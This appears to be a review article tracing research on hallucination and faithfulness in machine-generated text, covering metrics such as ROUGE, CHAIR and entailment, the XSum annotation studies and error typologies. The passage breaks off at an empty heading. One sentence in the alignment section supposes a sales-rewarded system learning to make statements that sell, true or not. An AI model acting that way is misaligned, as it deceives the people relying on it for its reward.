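# Hallucination and Faithfulness Research in Text Generation, and How It Joined Work on AI Honesty

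## The basic terms and how text generators are trained

In research on computer-generated text, *hallucination* first meant content that the text's source does not support. For example, a program that summarizes a news article and gets the winner of an election wrong has hallucinated in this sense. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, took up the problem in about 2018. They used *faithfulness* for the opposite property, which a text has when its source supports every claim in it. From about 2019, researchers in AI alignment, a field that studies how to make AI systems serve people's aims, asked how to build language models that do not state falsehoods, or that do not assert what they do not believe. The two lines of work met when both groups began studying the same chat assistants. By then, many people used "hallucination"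 for any confident false statement by a model, whether or not the model had a source.

### Three questions about a statement

Research on *faithfulness* is about whether a given source supports a statement. NLP researchers use *factuality* for whether a statement is true, and alignment researchers use *truthfulness* to mean that a system avoids stating falsehoods. Research on *honesty* is about whether the speaker believes the statement.

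Whether a source supports a statement is separate from whether the statement is true. Suppose an office memo gives 1923 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Sydney Harbour Bridge* page, construction started in 1923 and the bridge opened on 19 March 1932. A one-sentence summary of the memo that gives the opening year as 1923 is faithful but false, while one that gives it as 1932 is unfaithful but true. An archivist cataloguing the memo needs the first summary, but a tourist is better off with the second.

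NLP researchers have not always distinguished factuality from faithfulness. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) notes that the meaning of "factuality" depends on what a researcher takes as the fact. Some researchers compare the output with its source, which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses world knowledge as the standard instead, and the survey follows it. By that definition, the 1932 summary is factual but not faithful.

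Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explained in *Truthful AI* (2021) that one can check whether a system is truthful by comparing its statements with the world. Honesty is harder to test because one has to compare the statements with the system's beliefs, and that requires some account of what it means for a language model to believe anything.

"Faithful" has another meaning in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. There, an explanation is faithful if it reflects the reasoning the model actually used to reach its answer. Hallucination researchers use the word to mean faithful to a source, so a summary can be faithful to its document even if nobody knows how the model produced it.

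### Generation with and without a source

Faithfulness only makes sense where there is a source. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, divided text generation into two kinds on this basis. In *directed* generation, the output is a constrained transformation of an input, such as a translation of a sentence or a summary of an article. In *open-ended* generation, the program continues a given opening, with wide freedom in what comes next. One of their openings was a mock news report about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which a program has to make things up to continue. Researchers on open-ended generation therefore worried mostly about dull or repetitive text, as Maynez and colleagues pointed out, whereas a summarizer must stay faithful to its document, or at least factual.

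What counts as the source varies by task. Ji and colleagues listed the document itself for summarization, tables and other non-linguistic data for data-to-text systems, and the preceding conversation or a set of knowledge sentences for dialogue. They found very little tolerance for unsupported content in summaries and data reports, and more in open conversation, where users also want the system to be engaging. They reported that research on question answering mostly took world knowledge as the source, in which case checking whether an answer is supported means checking whether it is true. Support and truth remain separate questions when a system answers from a document the user supplies.

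Many authors call directed generation *conditional generation*, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the term more broadly for any text that a model produces by continuing a prompt. Their usage fits present-day chat models, for which a source is just part of the prompt. The same model may summarize a memo in one exchange and answer a question about bridges without any document in the next.

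### Training on the next word

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a token being a word or a piece of one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model receives "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, in a vocabulary of four words for simplicity. The probability of a whole text is the product of such steps. For an output $y$ of $T$ tokens and a source $D$,

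$$P(y \mid D) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1 \ldots y_{t-1}, D).$$

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that it gives high probability to text that people wrote. In summarization that text is the *reference*, a summary by a human author. The University of Washington's *Natural Language Generation* (2026), a set of course slides, writes the quantity to minimize, the *loss*, as a sum over the tokens of the human text. With the source added it reads

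$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y^*_t \mid y^*_1 \ldots y^*_{t-1}, D),$$

where the asterisk marks the reference. If the next word in the human text is "all", the model in the textbook example incurs a loss of −log 0.44, or about 0.82. Had the next word been "that", the loss would have been about 2.53. After each prediction the procedure discards the model's guess and supplies the correct word before asking for the next one. The name for this is *teacher forcing*, and for the method as a whole *maximum likelihood training*.

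The formula lets the model use the source but has no term for whether the source supports the output. Suppose the training set includes the memo about the bridge, which says 1923, and a summary by someone who knew the right year and wrote 1932. The loss then falls as the model shifts probability from 1923 to 1932, so the model learns from this example to depart from its source. If the person had copied 1923, the same formula would have taught the model to follow the memo. The year also has no more weight in the sum than the word "the". Maynez and colleagues concluded more generally that this kind of training does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful, and that a text inconsistent with its input can still have a reasonable likelihood.

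### Decoding

A trained model supplies only probabilities, and *decoding* is the procedure that turns them into text. The simplest method is *greedy* decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and cannot revise earlier choices. Suppose a model gives one opening word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, but the best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after the first and 0.9 after the second. Greedy decoding picks the first word and produces a text with a probability of 0.18, although the second word would have led to one with a probability of 0.36.

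Comparing every possible text is infeasible because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. *Beam search* is the usual compromise. At each step it keeps the K partial texts with the highest total log probability and drops the rest. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026) give 5 to 10 as the usual range for K. A beam of two would have found the better text in the example above.

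A wider beam finds more probable outputs but often produces worse text. Translation researchers call this the beam search curse, and according to *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020), many of them attribute it to the models' built-in bias towards short sentences. The failure is more obvious in open-ended generation. When Holtzman and colleagues gave the unicorn story to GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI language model, and decoded with a beam of 32, the output soon fell into a loop and repeated the name of a Mexican university. With a beam of 64 or more, the search ended the text immediately.

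*Sampling* draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. It avoids the loops but has a weakness of its own. Tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a tiny probability, and together they have enough for the procedure to pick one of them fairly often. From the same unicorn prompt, plain sampling produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Practitioners therefore change the distribution before they draw from it:

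- *Temperature* divides the model's raw scores by a number before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the 0.44 for "all" in the textbook example rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding.
- *Top-k* sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.
- *Nucleus* sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With p at 0.9, the textbook example loses only "that", and the other three words share out its probability in proportion.

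Nucleus sampling considers more candidate words where many would fit and fewer where only one or two would. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 Large and compared decoding methods by how closely the text resembled human writing in its likelihood, diversity and repetition. Nucleus sampling did best overall, and human ratings of quality supported the result. None of these measures tests whether the text is true, which is reasonable for fiction. Beam search was the usual method at the time for directed tasks such as translation and summarization.

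### Overlap and entailment

The standard score for comparing summarization systems was ROUGE, which a computer can calculate quickly. It measures word overlap between an output and a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Authors usually report the F1 score, which balances the share of the output's words that occur in the reference against the share of the reference's words that occur in the output.

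ROUGE compares a summary with a reference summary, not with the source. If the reference for the memo is "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923", the unfaithful summary with 1932 shares six of its seven words and scores 86 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. "Sydney got its harbour bridge in 1923", a faithful paraphrase, shares five of the seven and scores 71. The gap is wider on ROUGE-2, where the unfaithful summary scores 83 and the paraphrase scores 33.

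Real outputs show the same weakness in a milder form. Maynez and colleagues printed machine summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One summary called him Nigel, made him leader of UKIP, a rival party, and said he had already been elected. It still scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, against 66.7 for a summary that got the story right. ROUGE-1 ranked this pair correctly, but a reader who saw only the 45.7 could not tell that almost every fact in the summary was wrong.

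*Entailment* comes closer to what faithfulness requires. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Researchers train natural language inference (NLI) models to predict this relation, typically by labeling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Given the memo, a model should label the 1923 summary as entailment and the 1932 summary as contradiction. The sentence "Jack Lang opened the bridge" is correct, since Lang was the premier who performed the ceremony, but its label should be neutral because the memo does not mention him. Content that misrepresents the source is an *intrinsic* hallucination, and content that nobody could infer from the source is an *extrinsic* one. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores tracked human judgments of faithfulness more closely than ROUGE did.

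Even a perfect NLI model would pass the 1923 summary. It tests support, and a mistaken source supports mistaken sentences.

### Learning from human preferences

Jurafsky and Martin describe the training of a modern language model in three stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. *Instruction tuning* continues the training with the same loss on instructions paired with suitable responses. The last stage uses preference data, in which people have compared two continuations of the same text and marked one as accepted and the other as rejected. Training on this data makes the accepted kind more likely.

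*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the best-known method for this last stage. Developers usually start by training a separate *reward model* on the comparisons to predict how much a person would like an output. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Unlike maximum likelihood training, RLHF scores text that the model itself has produced, but the scores are based on what people prefer. A rater with only the memo at hand would probably choose the summary with 1923, a rater who remembered the right year might choose 1932, and a rater in a hurry might choose whichever read better.

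The textbook calls this last stage "alignment", but the research field of that name is much broader and predates the method's use in chat assistants. Evans and colleagues describe the field's aim as building AI systems that are motivated to help a human principal, the person they act for, achieve that person's goals. Researchers worry that training may produce a system that pursues other goals. One way such a system could do harm is by making false statements. For example, a system rewarded for sales may learn to choose whatever statements sell, true or not. Evans and colleagues treated truthfulness as a separate problem from alignment, but they expected progress on either to help with the other.

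## The first reports of unsupported output, 2017 to 2019

### From image enhancement to errors in text

Computer vision researchers used "hallucination" for invented detail that they wanted. In 2000, Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade presented "Hallucinating Faces", a method for sharpening a low-resolution picture of a face by adding pixels that fitted the usual pattern of a face. In *Why “Hallucination”?*, an essay on the history of the term, Pearson (2024) found an earlier example in Eric Mjolsness's 1985 thesis on cleaning up fingerprint images. Mjolsness used the word for the stage at which a network produces clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input.

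Text researchers had a separate and even older use for the word. In a 1982 report on automatic summarizing, John Tait criticized an early text-parsing technique called FRUMP because it found the expected content in a text regardless of what the text contained. He called this "the hallucination of matches". He was most bothered that the system gave no sign of difficulty, and he thought producing no analysis would have been better. Pearson writes that computer scientists coined the term repeatedly, and doubts that the vision researchers' sense ever spread to text processing. The word's two senses, useful detail in vision and error in text, may therefore have developed separately.

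Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used the word "hallucinate" in a 2015 blog post about a neural network that made up plausible web addresses. The network was continuing text without a source. In 2017, two groups applied the word to systems that worked from a source.

### Fluent reports and translations

In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) trained neural networks to write basketball reports from box scores, the tables of statistics for each game. Their main dataset had about 4,900 games. Each game had a professionally written report of about 340 words and, on average, 628 table entries.

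They also built an automatic check. A second model picked out pairs of a name and a number from a report, such as "Miami Heat" and "95", and predicted what the number stood for, such as points. A program then looked for the resulting record in the table. On the test games, the table contained 71.8% of the records extracted from the best neural system's reports. The share was 99.3% for a simple template that put the figures of the six top scorers into fixed sentences. Yet the neural system scored higher on BLEU, the usual word-overlap score in translation research, with 14.5 against the template's 6.8. The checker was imperfect, since even the human-written reports reached only about 92% on the development games. But human raters also found more contradictions with the table in the neural reports, with 1.48 per sentence for this system in a simpler decoding setting, against 0.70 for the human-written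 reports.

One report generated by a neural model began with a Utah Jazz win over the Houston Rockets in Salt Lake City. It then stated that "the Rockets were able to out-rebound the Rockets" and had therefore won "in front of their home crowd". Wiseman and colleagues wrote that the model "hallucinates factual statements" like this last phrase, which was presumably likely under the language model but had no support in the table.

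Translation systems could produce output unrelated to the source text. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained German–English systems of two types, neural and an older statistical type that translates phrase by phrase, on each of five kinds of text: law, medicine, software, the Koran and film subtitles. They then tested every system on all five kinds. The two types scored similarly on the kind of text they were trained on, but the neural systems did worse on other kinds in almost every case. For example, the neural system trained on medical text scored 3.9 BLEU on legal text, while the statistical one scored 10.2.

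The neural errors were also harder to notice. Given the subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), the neural system trained on software texts produced "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls". The statistical system trained on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around", which readers could easily recognize as a failed translation. Koehn and Knowles worried that "hallucinated content" would mislead people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign text.

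Scarce training data had a similar effect. With fewer than 400,000 words of English training text, a neural English–Spanish system translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into a Spanish phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. With 16 times as much data, it got most of the sentence right but replaced "Republican" with "Syrian".

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018), a Google paper that later authors cite as Lee et al., used the word "hallucinations" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". It described a method for provoking such translations, applied it to many common variants of the neural architecture, and reported that a simple search was enough to find examples. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via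 Model Introspection* (2023) points out that these experiments used artificially altered inputs, and that hallucinations are infrequent when systems translate naturally occurring text.

### Counting absent objects

For image captions, the source is a picture. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured how often captions mention things that the picture does not show. Their metric, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), has two versions. One counts objects and the other counts sentences:

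$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{h}{m}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{k}{n}$$

Here the captions name $m$ objects, $h$ of which are missing from the picture. They contain $n$ sentences, $k$ of which name at least one missing object.

To compute them, a program maps the words of a caption to 80 object categories from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. "Player", for instance, becomes "person". The program then checks whether each object is among those that annotators outlined in the photograph or mentioned in their own captions. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both kinds of annotation because, with only one, the program would have counted some correct words as hallucinations. The annotators' captions leave out some objects, and the outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "tables".

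One system captioned a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. One of the three objects the caption mentioned was absent, so its CHAIR<sub>i</sub> was 0.33 and its CHAIR<sub>s</sub> was 1. Another system's caption left out the bench and scored 0 on both, the best possible result. The caption with the bench still scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, by 0.87 to 0.54.

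On the usual test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions mentioned an absent object, depending on the system. Rohrbach and colleagues also retrained five of the systems, using reinforcement learning to raise their CIDEr scores directly, and three of the five then hallucinated more. In one of these three, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2 while the share of captions with an absent object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

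CHAIR misses most kinds of caption error, including objects outside its 80 categories and wrong colors, actions and numbers. It also depends on hand-written matching rules, such as one that stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. Adding CHAIR<sub>i</sub> to CIDEr modestly raised the correlation with people's ratings of captions, from 0.28 to 0.32. Researchers still use CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, generated by models that take both images and text. Each additional object mentioned is another chance for error, so the caption-level rates for these long descriptions are not comparable with those for the one-sentence captions of 2018.

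### Summaries that scored well

An *extractive* summarizer copies sentences from the document, while an *abstractive* one writes its own. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful to the Original*, believed they were the first to study whether abstractive summaries are faithful. Their systems compressed the opening sentence of a news article into a headline. The researchers read 100 headlines from a standard neural system and judged 68 faithful and 27 fake, with five too incomplete to judge. One source sentence reported a delay in the return of Bosnian Muslims to their homes after the UN refugee agency withdrew from a joint scheme. In the generated headline, the Muslims were postponed instead of their return, and the agency had left Bosnia instead of the scheme. The headline still scored 57 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference headline.

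Cao and colleagues then used grammatical analysis to extract short factual statements from each source sentence and gave them to the network as a second input. Only six of 100 headlines from this system were fake, and its average ROUGE-1 score rose from 34.2 to 37.3.

Later authors overgeneralized the first result. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports it as about 30% of summaries "generated by abstractive models", although Cao and colleagues had examined only one system. Even for that system, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 19% to 36%.

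In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) provided better support for the figure. They inspected 200 summaries of whole news articles, written by randomly chosen abstractive systems, and found that 60 were inconsistent with the article. One article was about Brady Olson, a teacher who tackled a student gunman, but according to the summary, Olson "opened fire on Monday morning".

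The benchmarks did not reveal errors like this. Researchers compared systems by ROUGE and sometimes asked people to rate relevance and fluency, but neither method explicitly checked the facts. Kryściński and colleagues tested whether ROUGE did so indirectly. Five people rated each summary that 13 systems produced for 100 articles, scoring its relevance, consistency with the source, fluency and coherence. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and consistency was 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It fell to 0.03 when each article had ten human references instead of one. ROUGE did no better on the other three qualities, so it was a poor measure of summary quality in general.

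A single reference summary reflects one person's choice of what matters. When five annotators picked the important sentences in articles averaging about 17 sentences, at least three agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article. A good summary can therefore share few words with the reference.

Copying the first three sentences of an article, which invents nothing, scored 40.2 on ROUGE-1. The ten abstractive systems scored between 39.5 and 41.5, so the best of them beat copying by 1.3 points. About 30% of the sampled abstractive summaries had factual errors. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues classified such errors in a large human evaluation.

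### Why researchers treated it as a matter of quality

These researchers built or tested systems for a single task, and each task came with a source. A translation unrelated to its German original was bad, whatever the network might "believe". Koehn and Knowles listed the problem alongside rare words and long sentences. They described the systems as sacrificing adequacy (conveying the content of the original) for fluency. Kryściński and colleagues treated consistency as one of four qualities of a good summary. In 2021, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, still placed hallucinations at the extreme end of a spectrum of translation "pathologies".

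Early researchers also considered the people who would read the output. Cao and colleagues thought that unfaithful summaries could seriously mislead readers and were "nearly useless in practice". Agarwal and colleagues worried about losing users' trust. Rohrbach and colleagues cited research on visually impaired people, some of whom prefer a correct caption to a complete one. But these researchers described the harms as the result of a faulty product, and tried to reduce them with better inputs, training and metrics. Even Cao and colleagues, who wrote of "fake" facts and "counterfeiting", explained the errors mechanically, saying that the network tended to treat whichever words stood near a verb as its subject or object. Researchers later looked more widely for causes in training data and decoding.

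Researchers rarely raised the question of honesty, probably because systems such as headline generators could not answer questions about their own output.

### The dispute over the word

The term "hallucination" became much more common after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but its meaning had already broadened by then. In *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024) examined 103 papers, mainly from the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP research. They counted 31 different ways of framing the term, and only 44 papers defined it. At least 43 of the 87 papers that tried to measure hallucination did not define it.

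One definition of hallucination in the audit was false information that the input does not support, and another was overconfident but erroneous assertions. A model that confidently repeats the wrong opening year from the memo about the Sydney Harbour Bridge has hallucinated by the second definition but not by the first.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also surveyed 171 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics. About 54% preferred "hallucination" or had no other word to offer. The survey combined these two answers, so it is unclear how many actively supported the term. Of the remaining respondents, about 40% favored "fabrication", less than a fifth of the whole sample. One of them objected that "hallucination" makes AI seem human, as if it had senses that could deceive it. Others preferred "confabulation", the creation of false memories without intent to deceive. A supporter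 of that word argued that "fabrication" wrongly suggests intent.

Pearson similarly objects to "hallucination" because he thinks it brings in ideas of perception, intention and consciousness that make language models harder to understand. He also discusses an argument by Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu that the word makes false output look like an exception in a system that otherwise reports reality. They proposed "bullshit" instead, meaning speech meant to sound right without regard for the truth. The writer Naomi Klein has accused the industry of choosing "hallucination" to feed its own mythology. Pearson thinks the word is useful for hype but rejects the idea that anyone invented it for that purpose, since Tait and Mjolsness were using it in the 1980s. He would rather revive the vision researchers' sense, in which everything the system generates is a hallucination, accurate or not.

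Calling all output hallucinated would suit a critic of chatbots better than a researcher who has to count errors, because the researcher would need another word for mistakes such as describing a bench that is not in the photograph. "Confabulation" and "fabrication" mark errors, but they also come from human behavior, and "confabulation" implies a memory. The strongest practical reason for keeping "hallucination" is that changing the word would not settle what it means. About 12% of the survey's respondents had a different reason, since they associated hallucination with creativity, which they valued in storytelling and image generation.

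Narayanan Venkit and colleagues thought the term "hallucination" was inadequate, but they recommended clearly defining all the competing terms rather than choosing a single replacement. One respondent proposed using "inconsistency" for output that conflicts with instructions or context and keeping "hallucination" for factual errors. Under that proposal, a translation unrelated to its source, which Agarwal and colleagues called a hallucination in 2018, would be an inconsistency.

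## Classifying unfaithful summaries, 2020 to 2022

### A large study of BBC summaries

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues at Google had people read one-sentence news summaries and mark every passage that the article did not support. The researchers used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. Each article's reference summary is the introductory sentence that its journalist wrote. They chose XSum because single sentences are fairly easy to annotate and because a system cannot do well on it by copying sentences from the article.

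They picked 500 articles at random and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and four by neural networks:

- *PtGen*, a recurrent network that can copy words from the article
- *TConvS2S*, a convolutional network that also receives information about the article's topics
- *TranS2S*, a Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) trained only on XSum
- *BertS2S*, a Transformer of the same design that started from the weights of BERT, a Google model pretrained on a large body of text

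Three trained annotators judged each of the 2,500 pairs of article and summary. They labeled every unsupported passage as intrinsic (misrepresenting the article) or extrinsic (adding to it), and ignored whether the summary was otherwise any good. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked the same word. The results, as percentages of the 500 summaries from each source, were:

| Summaries by | Faithful | Faithful or true | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type |
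|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 24.7 | 27.3 | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| TConvS2S | 21.5 | 26.9 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| TranS2S | 20.7 | 25.3 | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| BertS2S | 26.9 | 34.7 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| Journalists | 23.1 | not checked | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

The journalists' summaries had a higher hallucination rate than two of the systems' summaries. Most of the unsupported content in the journalists' summaries was extrinsic, because an article's introductory sentence often gives background that the rest of the article leaves out. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) analyzed the same 500 human-written summaries in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*. They found extrinsic hallucinations involving named entities, such as people and places, in 35.9% of the summaries and involving numbers in 18.2%. Systems trained on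 XSum therefore learned from reference summaries that often included information missing from their source texts.

In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the hallucinated machine summaries were true. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' summaries were factual and left them out. A summary counted as factual only if all three annotators judged it true. Across the four systems, about 6% of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations met this standard, and about 10% did for BertS2S. The paper's conclusion that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous is based on these judgments. But the annotators judged whole sentences, so a summary with three true additions and one false one counted as erroneous. The share of individual additions that were false could have been much lower than 90%.

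The rates also depend on the rule for combining annotators' votes. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of 11 annotated datasets for testing automatic consistency metrics, converted the same judgments into a yes-or-no label by majority vote. By that measure, 10.2% of the 2,500 summaries were consistent with their articles, compared with about 23% under the original rule. A summary now failed if two annotators had marked any words in it, even different ones, whereas Maynez and colleagues had required three marks on the same word.

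Pretraining seemed to help. BertS2S produced more faithful summaries than TranS2S, and 7.8% of its summaries were unfaithful but true, against 4.6% for TranS2S. Maynez and colleagues attributed this to background knowledge from BERT's pretraining text. There is better evidence that pretraining helped with truth than with faithfulness, since the two systems did not differ significantly in their rates of intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. PtGen, which could copy words from the article, had the fewest extrinsic hallucinations and the most intrinsic ones, which suggests that it often copied the right words but combined them wrongly.

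### The Goldsmith article

The article about Zac Goldsmith shows how the definitions work. It reported that Goldsmith had won the Conservative primary for mayor of London with 70% of the 9,227 votes and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system summarized this as an election victory for "Nigel Goldsmith".

The TranS2S summary called Khan a former mayor of London. This hallucination is intrinsic because Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article, but the article does not say that he had held the office. The TConvS2S summary called Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", which is also intrinsic, since the article does not say whether he had run before. The name "Nigel" in the PtGen summary is extrinsic because it does not occur in the article. The same summary called Goldsmith the leader of UKIP. This error fits the intrinsic type, since the article mentions UKIP,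 but only because he hoped to attract its supporters. The BertS2S summary was faithful, as it said only that Goldsmith would contest the mayoral election.

A fifth system, based on an early GPT model, placed the election in 2016, as the journalist's own summary did. The year is correct, but the article does not give it. Maynez and colleagues therefore classed "2016" as an extrinsic hallucination that is also factual. The system's summary as a whole was still false, because it named the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and had him seeking Labour's nomination. (The researchers had left this system out of the human evaluation because of its low ROUGE scores.)

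Even "2016" is hard to classify. The definition exempts anything a reader can infer from the document, and according to the article, the current mayor, Boris Johnson, will step down "next year". A reader who knew the article was from 2015 could work out the election year, so the label depends on whether the publication date counts as part of the source.

### Finer types of error

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, argued that labeling a whole summary as factual or not does not show what kinds of error a system makes. They defined seven types of error, based on linguistic theories of how sentences describe events and how they connect in a text. Their examples all come from one short source text, which says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the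 initial outbreak in 2014. To make the vaccine, scientists had to sequence Ebola's DNA, find candidate vaccines and complete successful trials. The text also says that scientists thought a COVID-19 vaccine was unlikely to be ready in the year of writing, although trials had begun. Some of the examples below are reworded.

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation error | What happened | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
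| Entity error | Who or what took part | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Circumstance error | Time, place or manner | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference error | What a pronoun or similar expression refers to | The first Ebola vaccine won approval in 2019. They say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year. |
| Discourse link error | The order of events or a causal link | Scientists have to show successful human trials and then sequence the DNA of the virus. |
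| Out-of-article error | The information is not in the source | China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Grammatical error | The sentence makes no sense | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

The out-of-article error corresponds to extrinsic hallucination. Most of the other types subdivide what Maynez and colleagues called intrinsic hallucination, based on the mistake's role in the sentence rather than where the wrong words came from.

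Pagnoni and colleagues had crowd workers apply the scheme to 2,250 machine summaries, 1,000 from XSum and 1,250 from CNN/DailyMail, a news collection whose summaries average three sentences. They found errors in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries. Error rates depended more on the collection than on the system. PtGen's design, for example, had an error rate of 26% on CNN/DailyMail, where it could copy whole sentences, and over 96% on XSum. Out-of-article and entity errors were the most common on XSum, while entity and coreference errors were the most common on CNN/DailyMail. The finer error types also showed that pretrained systems made fewer errors about events and participants on CNN/DailyMail, but still had problems with pronouns and the links between sentences.

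Annotators agreed less on these types of error than on whether a sentence was factual. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual. It was only 0.39 on the type of error in sentences that all three annotators had rejected. Maynez and colleagues had reached between 0.67 and 0.73 when their annotators classed each word as faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic, although their annotators were trained and their summaries were shorter.

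### The dispute over true additions

Maynez and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no consensus on whether a summarizer should be free to add a detail, such as "2016", that is missing from the document. They favored additions that improve a summary and are true given the document and background knowledge. They pointed out that people write summaries in their own words and draw on what they know. A good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience has to explain what that audience would not know.

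Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, gave stronger evidence that such additions could be useful. One article about asylum seekers referred only to "Mr Juncker", but the summary by BART, a pretrained system, called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which many readers would need to know. The researchers checked all 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. Of these, 862 were extrinsic, meaning unsupported by the articles. About half of the extrinsic items (441) were true, and the other 421 were either false or impossible to confirm online.

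This result does not contradict the figure of over 90%. Cao, Dong and Cheung counted single items and studied a different system, whereas Maynez and colleagues counted whole summaries and needed three annotators to agree that everything in them was true. (The later paper also gives 64.1% as the earlier study's rate of hallucination for BertS2S. That figure covers only extrinsic hallucinations, and the overall rate was 73.1%.)

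Cao, Dong and Cheung also looked for a way to tell true additions from false ones automatically. For each item $e$, they had one model estimate its probability from the rest of the summary, $c$, and another estimate it from $c$ and the source document $S$:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(e) = P(e \mid c), \qquad p_{\text{posterior}}(e) = P(e \mid c, S)$$

False additions tended to have a low probability on both measures, while true additions and supported items mostly had a high posterior probability. A classifier that used both probabilities and checked whether the item appeared in the document correctly judged whether the item was true in 91% of cases. Treating every item missing from the document as false was correct in 81%.

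*TRUE* takes the opposite position, requiring a text to be faithful to its source whether or not the text is correct. One reason it gives is that people's judgments of what is true depend on their knowledge, values and beliefs, while the source is fixed. The rule also matches the usual practice in entailment research, which considers only the given text. Pagnoni and colleagues likewise treated any information that a reader could not deduce from the article as an error. However, a summary that repeats its source's mistakes, such as the wrong year in the memo about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, counts as faithful under this rule.

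True additions are also risky because they can go out of date. Cao, Dong and Cheung found signs that BART had learned many of its true additions from the XSum training articles. A system that learned to call Juncker Commission president while he held the post could easily keep doing so in summaries of articles written after he left in 2019. The reader of such a summary could not tell which details came from the article.

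Trying to remove every unsupported item from a summary can introduce errors. Chen and colleagues built a program that replaced suspicious names and numbers in a summary with others of the same kind from the article. Among 95 sampled summaries that it changed, the share of faithful summaries rose from 23.8% to 59.5%, but the share with intrinsic hallucinations also rose, from 1.7% to 29.1%. One original summary correctly said that the former German chancellor Helmut Kohl had died at 87. The article contained no correct replacement, so the program changed his age to 39.

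The strict rule is better for measuring faithfulness because annotators need only the source to apply it. But it is a poor guide to what makes a good summary, since most of the introductions that BBC journalists wrote fail it. Cao, Dong and Cheung avoided having to choose one rule for both purposes by first asking whether the source supported an item and, only if it did not, whether the item was true.

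### Van Deemter's logical objections

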